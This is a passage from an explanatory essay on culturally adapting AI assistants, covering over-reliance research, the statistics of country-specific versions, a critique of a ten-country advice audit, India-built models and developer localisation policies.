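| One design for everyone | Clear reasons may help people everywhere, as in the drone study | It may suit only the people the developer tested it on |
| A version for each country | Laws, health services and emergency numbers really are national | People within a country differ too much |
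| Wording set for each language | Translators have to choose the words anyway | Speakers of one language can belong to very different cultures |
| Adapting to each user's reliance | It responds to what she does, not where she comes from | The system rarely knows when it is wrong |
| Letting users choose | People know things about themselves that a developer can't | People may choose what they like over what helps them |
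| Testing in each market before release | It can find failures without any theory of culture | It is expensive, and finding a failure doesn't fix it |

Wording is probably the easiest part of a design to adapt. If Japanese readers see "I think" as ordinary politeness, a developer can look for a Japanese phrase that prompts them to check the answer, without deciding anything about Japanese culture. That phrase might not work for everyone who reads Japanese, but neither might a literal translation of "I think".

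Adapting to individual users also looks promising. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that each person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable during the study, but personality tests barely predicted it. Nationality is probably not a much better predictor than personality, so it makes more sense to observe what each user does.

Over-reliance is difficult to detect because it can only be measured on answers known to be wrong. In *Adjust for Trust*, each participant worked through 30 problems with known answers, helped by an AI that was right 71% or 64% of the time, so it made roughly ten mistakes per participant. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes ten mistakes in about 200 answers, and in ordinary use nobody marks them. Even if ten mistakes were marked and a user accepted five of them, her true rate of over-reliance could plausibly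 be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

An employer could get around this by mixing practice cases with known answers into a loan officer's work. It would be much harder to justify giving a patient a wrong answer about her medicine to see whether she notices. A record of which people never check the AI's answers would also help anyone who wanted to sell them something.

Letting users choose their own settings avoids this kind of monitoring, but how satisfied users are with an AI is a poor guide to whether they trust it the right amount. In the ten-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76% of participants said they would prefer an even more humanlike chatbot. A settings menu would let them have one, but it wouldn't make them better at spotting its mistakes. Someone who believes the AI is never wrong also has no reason to turn on a warning.

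Testing in each market is the only option that would reveal a failure like the one in country B, but it takes many participants. To reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points between two markets in how often people follow wrong answers, a company would need about 390 people in each. This assumes that each person sees one wrong answer and about half follow it. Showing each person several wrong answers would reduce that number, but the company would have to repeat the test when a new model changed how the answers sound.

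### How often a national version would miss

The chatbot experiment also shows how badly nationality can sort people. The two clusters of countries differed by 0.57 standard deviations in how human the chatbot seemed. Suppose ratings in both clusters follow a normal curve with the same spread, and the clusters are equally large. If we pick one person at random from each, the chance that the one from the higher cluster gives the higher rating is:

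P(higher-cluster person rates higher) = Φ(0.57 / √2) ≈ 66%

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. We divide by √2 because the difference between two randomly chosen people's ratings varies more than one person's rating does.

Now suppose a company makes one version for people who rate the chatbot above the midpoint between the two averages, and another for people who rate it below. It can't see anyone's rating, so it gives everyone in the higher cluster the first version and everyone in the lower cluster the second. Each cluster's average is 0.285 standard deviations from the midpoint, so the share of people who get the wrong version is:

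P(wrong version) = Φ(−0.285) ≈ 39%

A coin toss would assign the wrong version 50% of the time, so nationality helps only a little. Getting only 10% wrong would require a gap of about 2.6 standard deviations, more than four times as large.

This calculation may slightly overstate the problem. A single rating is noisy, and if half the variation within each cluster is noise, the underlying gap is about 0.81 and the share of people with the wrong version falls to 34%. People close to the midpoint also lose little by getting the wrong version. But how human a chatbot seems to someone poorly predicts how much they rely on it, so a company that used these ratings to decide who needs a warning would probably misclassify more people than the formula predicts.

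Country-specific versions make more sense for things that differ by country, such as emergency numbers. Everyone in Germany needs the German number, regardless of how human they think the chatbot is.

### An audit of advice in ten countries

AI systems already respond to where users say they are from. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (April 2026) audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to agree to an arranged marriage. Each dilemma had one American version, in English, and three versions for each of nine other countries: one in a local language, one in that language with "I am from [country]" added, and one in English with the same addition. The audit collected 840 responses.

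Two other AI models rated each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for local values, based on the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values. The gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85), and India's was 0.82. Japan was the only exception, with advice 0.43 points more collectivist than local values. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to old stereotypes about Japan in the models' training data.

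These gaps are much less secure than they look, because most of the survey questions don't measure what the audit says they do. The audit lists the number of each question, and the World Values Survey's questionnaire shows what interviewers asked:

| Dilemmas | The audit's label | What the question is about |
|---|---|---|
| Career against parents' wishes, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor | Authority (Q71) | Confidence in the government |
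| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Divorce (Q45) | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Eldest child moving abroad, reporting a relative | Obedience (Q31) | Whether men make better business executives |
| Woman's career after marriage | Gender (Q75) | Confidence in universities |
| Mental health, religion against career | Religion (Q6) | How important religion is in life |

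Only the last row matches. If the scores come from the questions it lists, the audit compared advice about leaving an unhappy marriage with opinions about respect for authority. The average gap of 0.76 is then weak evidence about whether the advice fits local values.

Another problem with the Japanese exception is that, for four of the ten dilemmas, Japanese values score 5.00, the top of the scale, so advice to Japanese users could never come out as too individualist. Going by the audit's averages, that advice scored about 3.7, still on the individualist side of the midpoint.

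The ratings of the advice are more informative because they don't depend on the survey. They average about 4.2 for American users, 3.9 for Nigerians and 3.0 for Indians, which suggests that the models already adapt a good deal. But the AI judges knew which country each user came from, which may have influenced their ratings. The dilemmas also lean toward individualist advice. The woman whose husband wants her to stay at home says, "I do not want to give up my career", so an adviser who takes her wishes seriously will probably sound individualist in any country.

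The clearest result is that when users named their country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice didn't change significantly. The shifts are small, but we wouldn't expect two models to move in opposite directions if they were adapting to culture as intended.

### Models made for India

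One way to adapt AI to a country is to train a model for it. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models built for Indian users with six global ones and found that the Indian models were no better aligned with Indian culture.

The researchers first had each model answer ten questions from the World Values Survey to place it on a map of national values. With ordinary prompts, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any of the Indian models was. The researchers then selected 94 questions that Indians and Americans had answered differently in another international survey. None of the models leaned significantly towards the Indian answers. For example, 53% of Indians and 17% of Americans said that military rule would be a good way to govern their country. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, gave a 98% probability to the answer "very bad".

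Extra training on Indian data sometimes made models perform worse. On questions about Indian etiquette, such as whether it is acceptable to pass the salt with the left hand, Sarvam-M got 35% right, while the global model it is based on got 61%. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the training data is the problem, because developers translated much of it from English and the rest is small compared with what the original models learned from.

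In another experiment, 115 Indians wrote short texts, most of them with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. For texts about food or public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions weren't Indian. One participant chose India's Independence Day as her favourite festival, and Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, which is how Americans celebrate theirs. Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but it still wrote about "spices that tell a story".

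The Indian models were small, with at most 24 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. The comparison also treats India as a single culture, which the researchers acknowledge. Still, a company that offers a local version of its chatbot should have to show that this version is more accurate about the place than the original.

### What developers promise

OpenAI has published the most explicit policy on adapting a chatbot to different countries, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). It says that localising ChatGPT may affect its language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the response must say what kind of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added. OpenAI is piloting a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. It is also reportedly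 working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version for the United Arab Emirates that would suit the local dialect, culture and laws (eWeek, *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, 2026).

Tone and substance are hard to separate in statements of confidence. "I think it's safe" and "it's safe" differ both in tone and in what a patient learns about the risk. If a literal Japanese translation of the first sounds like politeness, the developer may have to change the wording to keep the substance. The policy doesn't cover such cases or specify whether warnings and explanations should vary between countries.

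Other companies have made a broader promise. At a summit in India in February 2026, leading AI developers endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as voluntary. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, one of the two commitments is to improve how companies evaluate AI across languages, cultures and local contexts, and companies should report their progress. Such evaluations could show that a model makes more mistakes in Hindi than in English, but companies would also have to test users to learn whether Hindi speakers notice those mistakes.

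### Whose idea of good judgement?

Even if adaptation worked well, people would disagree about whether it is right. One worry is that an AI that meets people's expectations will confirm trust it hasn't earned. If people in some country believe that machines don't make mistakes, a hesitant chatbot will seem broken to them. The company would please these users by making the chatbot sound confident, but they would then check its answers even less.

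Cultural fit may increase reliance, though the evidence is limited. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese and American participants edited AI-written email drafts. Some drafts were "high-context", the style the researchers associate with Japan, and others were "low-context", the style they associate with the United States. The researchers scored reliance based on how much of the AI's text people kept. Japanese participants averaged 0.90 for high-context drafts and 0.87 for low-context ones, while Americans showed no significant difference. The effect is small, and keeping a polite phrase isn't a mistake, but people might also rely more on a medical chatbot's wrong answers if its style fits their culture.

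The opposite worry is that a single standard would impose one culture's idea of good judgement on everyone. A designer in San Francisco may picture a careful user as someone who reads the explanation alone, looks up the sources and decides for herself. Someone else might check the answer with her aunt, who is a nurse. Her way of checking could be just as good, but researchers who observe people alone at a computer would count her as over-reliant.

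Circumstances also affect how cautious a person should be. Suppose an AI is right about a rash 90% of the time, and two women can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. One lives in Oslo and can see a doctor tomorrow who is right 97% of the time, so she should see the doctor. The other lives in a remote village and can only guess, which would be right 60% of the time, so she should follow the AI. A warning that sends both away from the AI would help the first woman and harm the second, even if they had the same values.

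The two worries conflict less when a question has a correct answer. Everyone is better off following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so developers can aim for that in every culture while varying the wording, examples and ways of checking. An adaptation that pleases users but makes them accept more wrong answers would be a failure in any culture.

No such test is available for questions about values. Agarwal and colleagues describe three ways for a model to handle disagreement: present the range of reasonable views, adopt whichever view the user asks for, or give each view as often as people in the population hold it. The last would be an odd way to treat an individual, because a model that matched Indian opinion would tell about half its users that military rule is a good idea. Presenting several views seems fairer, but someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and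 people in San Francisco and Delhi may disagree.
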